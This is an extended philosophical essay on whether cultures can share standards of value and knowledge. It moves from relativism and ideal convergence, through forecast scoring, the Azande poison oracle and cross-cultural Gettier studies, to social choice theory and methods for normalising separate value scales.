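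Alasdair MacIntyre accepts much of what relativists say about standards but rejects their conclusion. He writes in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that standards of justification "emerge from and are part of a history" (quoted in Mars Hill Audio's *How the Enlightenment Blinded Us*). In his view, people vindicate those standards by showing how they remedy the defects of earlier ones in the same tradition, and no neutral standpoint exists from which to assess all traditions at once.

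MacIntyre argues that a tradition can fail by its own standards. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* explains that a tradition makes progress by solving the problems that arise within its own point of view, and falls into an "epistemological crisis" when its resources no longer solve them. On this account, its members may then learn a rival tradition from the inside, as if it were a second first language. If they find that the rival can solve the problem and explain why their own tradition was bound to fail at it, they have reason by their own standards to judge the rival superior.

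Suppose a clan holds that avenging every killing keeps its families safe. Over three generations the feuds kill most of the young men, and neither truces nor blood money stops them. A neighbouring people has courts, and its judges can explain that the clan's remedies failed because each side counts the other's last killing as the first offence, so no act of revenge ends the feud. The clan can recognise the courts as a better answer without adopting anyone else's values, because it already wanted its families to be safe.

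But if the clan avenges its dead because it owes them vengeance, counting its surviving sons will not show that the practice has failed. One tradition may consider a problem fatal while another does not consider it a problem at all, as happened when Newton left the cause of attraction unexplained. MacIntyre's method also cannot decide between two traditions that are both in good order. Relativists therefore say that it works in some cases at best. They are probably right, but some cases are enough to refute the claim that people can never have a rational ground for leaving one incommensurable tradition for another.

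Bernard Williams was more sympathetic to relativism but wanted to limit its scope. Hilary Putnam, in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, describes him as drawing on the Kuhnian idea of incommensurability. Williams distinguished real confrontations between outlooks from notional ones. A confrontation is real if we could adopt the other outlook without losing our grip on reality. It is notional if we know about the outlook but could not live by it, as nobody today could live as a medieval samurai. Williams thought that moral appraisal is appropriate in real confrontations but has no proper use in notional ones. He called this view the relativism of distance.

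Williams argued that a way of life that is not an option for us, such as that of the samurai, is not open to our appraisal. *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture about Williams, calls this argument "seriously compressed in the wrong place". It does seem to need more support than he gave it, since it is unclear why being unable to become a samurai should stop anyone from thinking that samurai behaved badly. The problem matters less for living cultures than one might expect, because Williams thought that all confrontations between cultures in the modern world are real ones. His relativism therefore shields only past cultures from judgement. Present-day traditions can still criticise one another, although he warned that they may find no rational way to settle the dispute.

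### Limits set by human nature

Some standards may belong to no particular tradition because every human society needs them. David Wong, a defender of relativism, builds such standards into his view. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines meta-ethical relativism as the doctrine that there is "no single true or most justified morality". He accepts the doctrine but holds that a great many possible moralities are false. On his account, morality serves chiefly to make cooperation possible and to help individuals flourish. Any adequate morality will include reciprocity, the practice of returning good for good, because most people are somewhat self-interested. It also can't demand complete impartiality, because people become capable agents in families and other close relationships.

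Many moralities would pass these tests. Wong distinguishes those centred on relationships, which stress the goods of family and community, from those centred on rights, which stress individual freedom. They often contain the same values but rank them differently. In terms of the lawyer and the clarinettist, human nature limits how the values can be weighted, and each culture settles on a weighting within those limits. Wong thinks this explains "moral ambivalence", the experience of disagreeing with someone, seeing that they are reasonable, and becoming less sure that one's own view is the only right one.

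The size of the range is disputed. David Copp, who also ties justified moral codes to the needs of societies, expects these codes to be much alike, because all societies have the same basic needs and these outweigh most other considerations. One can also ask where the constraints get their authority. A caste society might cooperate smoothly for centuries while most of its members lead stunted lives. Wong can condemn it because he counts individual flourishing among the functions of morality. A defender of caste could answer that morality's function is order, and it's hard to see how one could refute this with a purely descriptive account of what moralities do.

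Isaiah Berlin would not have called himself a relativist of any kind. He compared relativism to a preference for coffee over champagne, which leaves nothing more to discuss. He thought values were different because we can imagine another culture's outlook and see how a human being could live by it. Berlin held that there are many such values within a common human horizon, that they are objective, and that they conflict. As Chang points out, he called values "incommensurable" when they could not be fully realised together. For example, a judge may be unable to impose a just punishment and also show mercy. This incompatibility doesn't rule out ranking the two values, since the judge might still choose correctly between them. Berlin also thought it implausible that such values are commensurable, but that claim needs a separate argument. His common horizon is also broad, because it includes values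 we can understand without approving of what people do for them, as when a reader of Homer understands the love of glory but doesn't think anyone should sack a city for it.

Martha Nussbaum comes closer to an actual scale. In 1993 she started from experiences that every society has to deal with and argued that each has a corresponding virtue, such as courage for fear, moderation for bodily appetite and justice for the distribution of resources. But societies have dealt with bodily appetite in ways that range from asceticism to hedonism. Nussbaum allows that more than one response may be correct and that local practice may help determine the details, so a critic can fairly ask how much human nature rules out.

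Nussbaum's later capabilities approach avoids some of this because it concerns what people are able to do and be, not how they ought to live. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the first has the capability to be well nourished. Her list has ten capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play, and she holds that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold on each. This amounts to a normative scale with ten dimensions. She denies that a surplus of one capability makes up for a shortage of another, so the scale can identify a society that fails people but often can't rank two societies that fail them in different ways. It also isn't neutral between traditions. Making room for choice is itself a value, and a community that regards obedience as the highest good may reasonably object to it.

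### Would ideally informed people agree?

Some philosophers expect more agreement than this, at least in principle. Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and that when we talk about reasons we assume all fully rational people would want the same thing done in a given situation. If they wouldn't, he argues, there would be no moral facts. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit expects that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same moral concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. Parfit doesn't think this agreement would make the beliefs true. But if there are moral truths that people can recognise, we would expect people to move towards them under these conditions, and a failure to converge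 would be a reason to doubt that there are such truths.

The best evidence for convergence is that moral arguments sometimes change people's minds, and that many disputes rest on factual mistakes, prejudice or self-interest. Objectivists can add that actual disagreement proves little, since nobody has been in ideal conditions. That is fair, but it makes the claim that people would converge in such conditions very hard to test.

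Sharon Street argues that what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values together with the facts, and that nothing guarantees everyone's values lead to the same place. A perfectly consistent Caligula, for example, could be fully informed about his victims' suffering and still have causing it as his deepest aim. Most of us would say that he is horrible, but Street sees no need to add that he has made a mistake in reasoning. She also argues, in a 2006 paper on evolution and moral realism, that natural selection strongly shaped what humans value. Nearly everyone cares about their children, and this helped our ancestors leave descendants whether or not there is any independent truth about the value of children. So even if all humans came to hold the same values, their agreement might reflect shared ancestry.

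Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "rational". If being rational includes giving weight to other people's suffering, then Caligula isn't rational and convergence is much easier to secure, but only because the definition already contains a moral value. If rationality requires only consistency and good information, the claim of convergence becomes bold and Caligula is a serious problem for it. Facts about law and music could correct the scores people give the two careers, but would not obviously change the weights.

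Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025), who study how AI systems should behave in a world of differing norms, object to using what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" as a working assumption. This is the idea that with enough time, information and freedom from bias, rational agents would arrive at one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They treat lasting disagreement as normal, and regard a person's values as products of the conventions and institutions around them. They also argue that it is hard to tell an important rule from a silly one from inside a culture, because people punish breaches of both in the same way. Anyone who tries to work out what humanity would agree on will therefore tend to mistake some local rules for universal ones.

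A defender of ideal convergence could reply that this shows how hard the ideal would be to apply but leaves open whether it is true. That is correct, but for someone building a common scale, the difficulty of applying the ideal matters more than its truth, because the scale can't be based on a point of agreement that nobody can identify.

### Agreeing on the norm and not on the reason

People often agree on what to do without first settling this question. While the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO asked thinkers from many traditions what they took human rights to rest on. Jacques Maritain, the French Catholic philosopher who introduced the resulting volume, described a meeting where someone was astonished that holders of violently opposed ideologies had drawn up a common list of rights. The participants replied that they agreed about the rights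 as long as nobody asked them why. The Declaration's drafters took a similar approach, removing the words "by nature" from the first article and leaving out any mention of God.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. The vote is weaker evidence of agreement between cultures than the count suggests, because governments cast the votes and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. Saudi Arabia abstained, partly because of the right to change one's religion. The American Anthropological Association had objected in 1947, declaring that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's.

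John Rawls developed a theory of this kind of agreement in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In what he called an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons based on their own beliefs. A believer may support religious freedom because they think forced faith is worthless to God, and an atheist because they think people should run their own lives. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which lasts only while neither side is strong enough to break it. If each side has its own moral reasons for the agreement, it can survive a shift in power. However, Rawls was writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy, who already share many institutions.

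Charles Taylor applied the idea across cultures in an essay on what he called an unforced consensus on human rights. He separated norms from the legal forms that enforce them and from the beliefs that justify them. Western lawyers speak of rights that an individual holds and can claim. A reforming Buddhist in Thailand, one of Taylor's examples, might reach many of the same norms through the demand for non-violence, without the Western picture of the person. Taylor hoped that agreement on norms would come first and deeper mutual understanding later, but he thought the agreement might remain fragile until people had some feeling for one another's reasons.

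Agreement like this requires much less than a common scale of value. The parties must be able to recognise the same acts under some description they all understand, and Davidson's argument gives some assurance that they can. Each must also class torture, for example, as forbidden. They do not have to know how much worse torture is than theft, or use the same unit to judge them.

The reasons matter again when a new case comes up, as the offer of a flood wall could divide the two villages that had both refused to cut down a forest. They also matter when two items on the Declaration's list conflict, as free speech and respect for religion often do. Article 29 of the Declaration permits limits on rights for "morality, public order and the general welfare", which leaves each government to weigh the conflicting items for itself. The parties would need shared priorities to settle such conflicts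 the same way everywhere, and the drafters had been able to agree partly because they didn't ask for them.

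## Do standards of knowledge and good reasoning hold across cultures?

People who disagree about tomorrow's weather can settle the matter by waiting to see what happens, which people who disagree about human rights can't do. If every dispute about belief could be settled this way, cultures could share a normative scale for beliefs even if they had none for values. But some disputes about belief are over what should count as a test, and these are much more like moral disputes.

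### Scoring forecasts

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. Rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose someone forecasts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. Each wet day scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each dry day scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Someone who says 50% every day scores 0.25 whatever the weather.

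Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier score by announcing a probability they don't believe. If someone believes that the chance of rain is *p* but announces *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* = *p*. The farmers who trust an elder and the farmers who trust a barometer could both use this score without sharing a theory of the weather. They would only have to state their forecasts as probabilities and agree on whether it rained. Unlike a questionnaire about purity, the score also has a zero that means the same thing to both groups.

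The score measures whose forecasts were closer to the truth on a particular list of questions, and someone has to choose the list. The barometer may be better for predicting tomorrow's rain but useless for predicting the start of the rainy season, which a farmer needs to know before planting. Easy questions also produce good scores, so anyone in a desert who predicts "no rain" every day will score very well.

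Accuracy is also different from understanding. A sailor with a tide table can predict high water to the minute without knowing that the moon affects the tides, while a student who understands the moon's pull may predict high water badly. A community that values explanation most and one that values prediction most could agree on how well each person explains and predicts the tides, but still disagree about who knows more about them.

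Even the penalty for error involves a choice. Suppose the elder is completely certain every day and is wrong one day in ten. The elder's Brier score is 0.10, which is better than the cautious forecaster's 0.16. But forecasters also use a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability someone gave to what happened. Under that rule, being completely certain and wrong even once makes the elder's score infinitely bad. Both rules favour honest forecasts, yet they rank these two forecasters in opposite orders. William James pointed out in 1896 that gaining truth and avoiding error are separate aims.

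### The poison oracle

Scoring a forecast is harder when the parties don't agree on how to find out what happened. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described the most discussed case in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), after living with the Azande of Central Africa in the late 1920s. The Azande blamed most serious misfortunes on witchcraft. To find out who was responsible, they fed poison to a chicken, asked the poison a question, and took the bird's death or survival as the answer. They then repeated the test on another bird with the question reversed, and accepted the answer only if one bird died and the other lived.

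The Azande recognized ordinary causes as well as witchcraft. When a granary collapsed on people sitting in its shade, the Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports. They used witchcraft to explain why it fell while those people were underneath. When an oracle gave a wrong answer, they could say that someone had gathered the wrong poison or broken a taboo, or that a witch had interfered. Each explanation made sense given their other beliefs, and together the explanations made the oracle almost impossible to refute.

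Evans-Pritchard noticed another apparent contradiction. The Azande held that witchcraft is a substance in the body that sons inherit from their fathers. Since the men of a clan are related through the male line, if one is proven to be a witch, all of them should be witches. The Azande could follow this argument but did not accept its conclusion, and they had little interest in the puzzle. Evans-Pritchard thought that the Azande reasoned well from mistaken premises, and that witches as they conceived them could not exist.

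The philosopher Peter Winch objected in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964) that what it means for a belief to agree with reality depends on the practice it belongs to, so nobody can step outside all practices to judge that science agrees with reality and Zande magic does not. On his reading, the oracle helped people live with misfortune and with their neighbours' resentment, and was not a failed attempt at science. He thought that a European who presses the puzzle about inheritance is asking for a theory the Azande never meant to offer.

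Winch was probably right that the oracle did more than predict. Evans-Pritchard ran his own household by it for a time and found this as satisfactory as any other method. But the Azande also wanted correct answers to questions such as whether a wife had been unfaithful or whether someone would die on a journey, and they carefully checked that the poison was good. Robin Horton, an anthropologist who worked in Nigeria, argued in 1967 that many traditional African ideas about spirits are explanatory theories, in which unseen beings play a role like that of atoms. If so, we can at least ask how well the theories explain things.

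An outsider could give the Azande oracle a Brier score for its answers about journeys, because both sides can see whether the traveller comes home. The Azande could confirm its answers about witches by consulting an oracle of higher standing or by opening a dead person's belly to look for witchcraft substance, but a visiting doctor would accept neither test.

### The charge of circularity

Someone who prefers the doctor's methods will probably cite their past success. But judging a method by its past success is one of the doctor's methods, and a loyal Zande could likewise ask the oracle whether oracles are reliable. Epistemic relativists conclude that evidence justifies a belief only relative to a system of epistemic standards, and that no facts make one system more correct than the others.

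The philosopher Paul Boghossian argues against relativism about knowledge in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). He takes seriously the objection that people can defend their way of reasoning only by using it, which is circular, but denies that this leads to relativism. Everybody has to start from some way of reasoning, and he thinks people may rely on their own until they have a legitimate reason to doubt it. In his view, meeting a community that reasoned quite differently and had far better science and technology would give them such a reason.

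Boghossian also doubts that the usual examples involve fundamentally different standards. Cardinal Bellarmine cited Scripture against the Copernican view that Galileo defended, but he presumably looked up to see whether the sun was shining. He relied on sight, memory and inference, as Galileo did, but also treated Scripture as evidence. The two men could have used the standards they shared to argue about whether Scripture deserves that status.

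His most difficult objection for relativists concerns their attitude to their own standards. Suppose an epistemic system consists of general principles, such as "if something looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red". Relativists say that no such principle is simply true, so it is unclear why they should follow any of them. They might say instead "according to my system, this is a reason", but that only describes the system. Agreeing that, according to astrology, people born in early August are bold does not give someone a reason to expect them to be bold.

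Martin Kusch, a current defender of relativism, replies that this misdescribes how people judge evidence. In his view, they learn largely from examples, much as judges work from precedents, and don't derive their verdicts from universal principles that they would have to call true or false. A person can be committed to one body of precedents while knowing that other communities have built up different ones. Kusch also denies that relativists must consider all systems equally good, because that would be the kind of neutral verdict they reject. They can still rank systems, as long as they admit that they are doing so from a particular standpoint.

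Kusch's version is easier to defend than the one Boghossian attacks, but it is also less of an obstacle to a common scale. On his version, the Azande and the doctor may share many precedents, including nearly all those for judging whether a chicken is dead. They could use these shared precedents to compare forecasts, even if neither side can defend the precedents without circular reasoning. How much people's standards overlap is then partly an empirical question.

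### Who counts as knowing

Experiments on this question have mostly used a kind of story that Edmund Gettier introduced in 1963, in which someone has a well-supported belief that is true only by luck. Most philosophers say that this person lacks knowledge, and they have used such judgments as evidence about what knowledge is.

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, tried these stories on students at Rutgers University in New Jersey. In one story, Bob thinks that Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Her Buick was recently stolen, and she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Only 17 of 66 Western students said that Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car, compared with 13 of 23 East Asian students and 14 of 23 students with family origins in the Indian subcontinent.

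In another story, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he always judges the temperature correctly, though he has no idea that he has this ability. About a third of the Western students, but only 3 of 25 East Asians, said that he knew the temperature. When the story instead had scientists sent by the community's elders make the change, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Weinberg and colleagues took this as a sign that the East Asian students were more sensitive to what a community accepts. They suggested that philosophers who appeal to "our" intuitions are doing "ethno-epistemology". But hardly anyone in any group thought that a lucky guess about a coin toss was knowledge.

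The difference over Bob's car seems to have been a fluke. Kim and Yuan, in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, gave the same story to Yale students, and 85.4% of 82 East Asians and 86.2% of 58 Caucasians said that Bob only believes. The East Asians answered much the same whether or not English was their first language. Two earlier replications had also failed to find the difference, although they departed further from the original method. Still, Kim and Yuan's participants were students at an American university who answered in English, so the study is a narrow test of whether cultures differ.

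*Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States in their own languages. In one story, a hospital tells Paul that it has admitted a Mary Jones, and he concludes that his wife Mary is in hospital. The patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital. The researchers asked participants whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital. They also asked them to choose between saying that he knows and saying that he feels as if he knows but doesn't actually know.

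Most of the Brazilian, Japanese and American participants denied that Paul knew, whichever way the researchers asked. Only about a third of the Bengali speakers in India denied it on the plain question, but on the contrasting question they did not differ significantly from the others. Machery and colleagues suspect that *jáná*, the usual Bengali translation of "know", can also mean something closer to "believe". A researcher who had asked only the plain question might have mistaken a difference between two words for a cultural difference in standards. In *No way around cross-cultural and cross-linguistic epistemology*, Machery, Barrett and Stich (2021) therefore argue that general claims about how people attribute knowledge need evidence from many languages.

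A larger study, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* by Machery, Stich and colleagues, used the hospital story at 24 sites in 17 languages, with 2,230 people in the final analysis. On the contrasting question, a majority denied knowledge at 23 sites, including among the Nasa, an indigenous people of Colombia. The exception was a sample of only 21 Bedouins in Israel. But on the plain question, most people in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran said that Paul knew, while most in Britain, Brazil, China and South Korea said that he didn't. The split isn't between East and West. People who did better on a short test of whether they could resist tempting but wrong answers were also more likely to deny that Paul knew, so some of the variation is between individuals in the same place.

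Whether people think a character in a story knows something can depend more on the story than on where they live. In *Registered Replication Report*, Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) gave three stories to 4,724 people in 19 countries and regions. Each story had one version in which the character plainly had knowledge and another in which luck intervened. People attributed knowledge in 56.6% of the plain cases and 42.7% of the lucky ones, and where they took part explained almost none of the variation. But the stories differed widely. In the plain versions, 71% attributed knowledge to a character called Darrel and only 35% to one called Emma.

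Some differences between countries may remain for particular kinds of story. People attribute knowledge less often when a character's evidence is only apparent, such as faked holiday photographs, than when it is genuine. In three experiments, Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey (*Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*) found that this effect wasn't fully the same in the United States and India. The wording of the question also affects people's answers. According to *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, studies that fix a character's evidence rarely find that people demand more of it when a mistake would have serious consequences, but studies that ask how much evidence the character needs consistently find this.

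The evidence counts strongly against the cultural gap reported in 2001. It is weaker evidence for a shared epistemic standard, because Gettier stories test only whether luck can spoil knowledge. Both multi-country studies of the hospital story excluded people from the main analysis if they thought Paul's belief unjustified. That makes sense for studying Gettier's question, but disagreement about what justifies a belief is just the kind one would expect between a Zande elder and a doctor. Two cultures could agree completely about Paul and still disagree about whether anyone learns anything from dreams or scripture.

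### Who counts as wise

Asking people whom they consider wise is a more direct way to learn what they consider good reasoning. The Geography of Philosophy project aimed to do this as part of a study of concepts of wisdom, knowledge and understanding in eight regions. The project deliberately began without a hypothesis, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Geography of Philosophy Reaches Across Cultures, Languages, Religions*.

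Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, asked people to imagine individuals facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. These included a scientist, a teacher, a doctor, a religious person, a 12-year-old and the participants themselves. People compared the individuals in pairs on 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically and caring about others' feelings, and then rated how wise each was. The study had 2,707 participants, according to the University of Waterloo's *People seen as wise share these characteristics, according to a new study*.

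The answers fell along two dimensions. One, reflective orientation, includes thinking before acting, controlling emotions and applying past experience. The other, socio-emotional awareness, includes caring about feelings and recognising that one might be wrong. All but three of the characteristics related to these dimensions in much the same way in all eight cultural regions. One exception was paying attention to nature or divinity, which stood out in the Meitei sample from India and in the South African samples.

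Reflection mattered more for wisdom ratings than socio-emotional awareness did, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.23. When two individuals seemed equally reflective, people tended to rate the more socio-emotionally aware one as slightly less wise, unless both seemed highly reflective. This effect was statistically significant in five of the eight regions. Regions also agreed more closely about who was reflective than about who was socio-emotionally aware. The average correlation between regions' placements of the same individuals was 0.97 for reflection and 0.81 for socio-emotional awareness.

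This is better evidence of a common descriptive scale than a shared verdict on one story would be, because it concerns the relationships among many judgements. But the researchers took the 19 characteristics from earlier philosophy and psychology, so the results could not reveal a local ideal of wisdom that was missing from the list. They also used convenience samples, and they conclude only that perceived wisdom has at least two dimensions.

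*Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (2025), a more recent study from the project, presented six everyday dilemmas to 3,517 people in 12 countries. Participants chose between following their intuition, thinking the matter over alone, asking friends, and using the views of a crowd. In every society, the most common choice was either intuition or private deliberation, although this preference for deciding alone was weaker where people saw themselves more in terms of their relationships. The science news site Refractor reports that between 9% and 22% of participants chose friends' advice, and between 2% and 12% chose the crowd. People also tended to think that private deliberation was the wisest method.

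They may be wrong about that, at least for some questions. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the middle guess of nearly 800 people at a livestock show came within 1% of the weight of an ox. Guessing weights isn't much like resolving a dilemma about a friend, but the example suggests that a way of deciding can be popular in every country and still be less accurate than one that hardly anyone prefers.

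### Facts behind moral disputes

If people came to share epistemic standards, they might also disagree less about morality, because some moral disputes rest on different beliefs about the facts. Correcting a mistaken belief can also change what people do. In a 2020 study, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed about 500 young married men in Riyadh. Most privately thought that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%. The men's own moral views hardly had to change, because a mistaken belief about their neighbours had held some of them back.

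Correct information can improve people's factual beliefs without changing their attitudes much. Many Americans overestimate how many immigrants live in the United States. In a series of survey experiments, Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin (2019) gave people the true number. People's estimates improved, but their attitudes to immigration barely changed. Their attitudes may have caused their errors, rather than the reverse. That would limit what shared standards can do, because people who agree in principle on how to judge evidence can still examine it less carefully when they like the conclusion.

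Nobody has a good estimate of how much moral disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on the facts, and individual cases are hard to interpret. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who studied Hopi ethics in the 1940s and 1950s, found that Hopi children played roughly with captured birds, which often died, and that adults did not object. He looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but found none. He concluded that the Hopi probably differed from other Americans in a basic attitude to animals. His conclusion is reasonable, but the Hopi may have held a relevant belief that he didn't think to ask about.

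Better information can also create moral disagreement, which is a problem for the hope that ideally informed people would come to agree. Suppose two town councils are deciding whether to close their markets for sixty days during an epidemic. One values saving a life at ten days of trade, and the other at four. Both mistakenly believe that closing would save three lives, a benefit worth 30 days of trade to the first council and 12 to the second, so both keep their markets open. Their shared mistake hides the difference in their values until they learn that closing would save eight lives. The figures then rise to 80 and 32, and only the first council closes its market.

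Some of the factual beliefs that matter most to morality are ones that no forecast can test. The people who killed their ageing parents so that the parents wouldn't be frail for ever in the next world were acting on a belief about what happens after death. Their neighbours could agree to settle every question about rain with Brier scores, which measure how closely forecasts match outcomes, but they would have no observed outcome to score this belief against.

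## How could separate value scales be converted into one?

The two councils that disagreed about closing their markets both valued lives in days of trade, but most traditions don't share a unit for measuring their values. Suppose the members of tradition A score four policies, P, Q, R and S, at 100, 5, 0 and 0, while the members of tradition B score them at 0, 10, 10 and 0. A mediator who adds up the scores gets 100 for P, 15 for Q, 10 for R and 0 for S, so P wins, but perhaps only because A's members use bigger numbers.

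### What the numbers leave open

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options that someone prefers. Following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, economists usually tie the gaps between the numbers to gambles. On this reading, A's score of 5 for Q means that A's members are indifferent between getting Q for certain and taking a gamble with a 5% chance of P and a 95% chance of S. (This treats a tradition as if it had one consistent set of preferences, which Moody-Adams would dispute.)

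As with temperatures, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so if *u* is a utility function for tradition A, then so is

*u′* = *a*·*u* + *b*, for any *b* and any *a* greater than 0.

With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0, A's scores become 1, 0.05, 0 and 0. These represent the same preferences as before, but the totals are now 1 for P and 10.05 for Q, so Q wins.

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen worked out what two scales must share before totals like these mean anything. Like Stevens's classification of scales, Sen's method depends on which changes can be made to the numbers without losing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that a statement is meaningful only if it stays true under all of those changes.

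| Changes that lose no information | What an observer can compare across traditions | A rule that this allows |
|---|---|---|
| A separate *a* and *b* for each tradition | Nothing | None that meets Arrow's conditions (below) |
| Any order-preserving change, the same for all | Levels: whether A does worse under Q than B does under P | Pick the policy with the highest minimum score |
| The same *a*, a separate *b* for each | Differences: whether A loses more than B gains | Pick the policy with the highest total |
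| The same *a* and the same *b* | Levels and differences | Either of these |

Someone who cares most about whoever does worst needs shared levels, while someone who adds up gains and losses needs only a shared unit. On the original scores, Q has the highest minimum, because its lower score is 5 and every other policy's is 0. If the mediator adds 20 to all of B's scores, P has the highest minimum, at 20. The same change raises every total by 20, so the ranking by totals stays the same.

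Even when the scales share both, the choice of rules is limited. Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that the available rules must still ignore a range of questions about distribution. For example, a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers shows that, under some further conditions, a rule must either give the worst-off absolute priority or rank options by their totals.

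### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could combine several people's rankings into one. He wanted the rule to work for every combination of rankings, to produce a complete and consistent ranking, and to put one option above another whenever everyone does. It also had to rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and it couldn't just copy one person's ranking. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions when there are three or more options. The theorem also applies when the rankings come from conflicting values rather than from voters.

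Sen showed that replacing the rankings with utility functions doesn't help as long as each function has its own zero and unit. To rank P against Q, the mediator may use only A's gap of 95 points and B's gap of 10. Because each unit is arbitrary, the mediator could rescale either gap to any positive size without losing information. The gaps therefore show only that A prefers P and B prefers Q, which the mediator already knew from the rankings.

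John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 is more encouraging. Suppose that each tradition's preferences over gambles are consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, that the overall ranking is consistent in the same way, and that it never goes against a preference that both traditions share. Then the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of the two utility functions:

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂.

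If the two scales share a unit and fairness calls for equal weights, the combined value is their total. But Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that the theorem doesn't supply the weights.

In the example, the choice between P and Q depends on *k*, the number of A points one B point is worth. Measured in A points, P's total is 100 and Q's is 5 + 10*k*, so P's total is higher if *k* is below 9.5 and Q's is higher if *k* is above it. R can't come first whatever *k* is, because B's members like it exactly as much as Q and A's members like it less. S can't come first either. The mediator can therefore drop R and S without knowing the exchange rate, just as the partial order ruled out the original lawyer's career.

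### Range, variance and equal say

Normalisation sets the exchange rate from statistical features of the scores, and different rules give different rates. Range scaling gives each tradition's worst option 0 and its best option 1. A's scores become 1, 0.05, 0 and 0, and B's become 0, 1, 1 and 0, so Q wins with 1.05 against 1 for P. Variance scaling instead divides each set of scores by its standard deviation, so that both sets are equally spread out. The standard deviation is about 42.63 for A and 5 for B, which gives P about 2.35 and Q about 2.12, so P wins.

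| What the rule makes equal | A points per B point | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw scores) | 1 | P |
| Gap between the mean and the worst option | 5.25 | P |
| Average distance from the median | 5.25 | P |
| Average gap between two options | 7.63 | P |
| Standard deviation | 8.53 | P |
| Range | 10 | Q |
| Gap between the best option and the mean | 14.75 | Q |

William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord try to choose among these rules in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They focus mainly on a single person who isn't sure which moral theory is true and wants to weight each theory by how likely it seems. That person faces the mediator's problem, because each theory has its own unit of value.

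One might try to set the rate by finding a case where the stakes are equal under two theories, but the result can depend heavily on the case chosen. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. If the stakes are assumed to be equal in worlds with one inhabitant, then in a world of billions they are far larger under the total view than under the average view. The total view then determines almost every decision that affects the size of the population, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. If the stakes are instead assumed to be equal in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view determines almost all of these decisions.

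MacAskill and colleagues conclude that theories which seem equally likely should get "equal say". This counts against the two rules in the table that use the gap between the mean and one extreme. On one theory, most options might be about equally good and a few terrible. A second theory might be its mirror image, with a few options far better than the rest. Both rules give these theories different weights, though it is hard to see why either should count for more.

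Range scaling has a different problem, because it can let a theory decide what someone should do even when they have almost no confidence in it. In one example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confidence in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer is at the door, and she could save her family with a lie. The ban sorts nearly all acts into two classes, permitted and forbidden, so range scaling makes one lie as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Sophie must then tell the truth, and would have to even if her confidence in the ban were 0.000001%.

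In their positive argument, a tradition's four scores are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. A tradition that is indifferent between all the policies has no influence on the result, and its point lies on the line where all four coordinates are equal. Distance from that line can therefore measure influence. A's point is about 85.3 from the line and B's is 10, so equal influence requires one point on B's scale to count for 8.53 points on A's. Equalizing the distances is variance scaling. But distance can be defined differently. The same argument leads to range scaling if distance means the largest difference on any one coordinate, and to the rule based on the median if distance means the sum of the differences.

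MacAskill and colleagues admit that ordinary distance isn't obviously the right kind of distance to use here. They prefer variance scaling partly because a second argument, based on voting power, also supports it. On that argument, a tiny increase in a person's confidence in a theory should improve their decisions, as judged by that theory, by the same amount whichever theory it is. These arguments narrow the options but don't settle the example, because range scaling and variance scaling give different answers to it.

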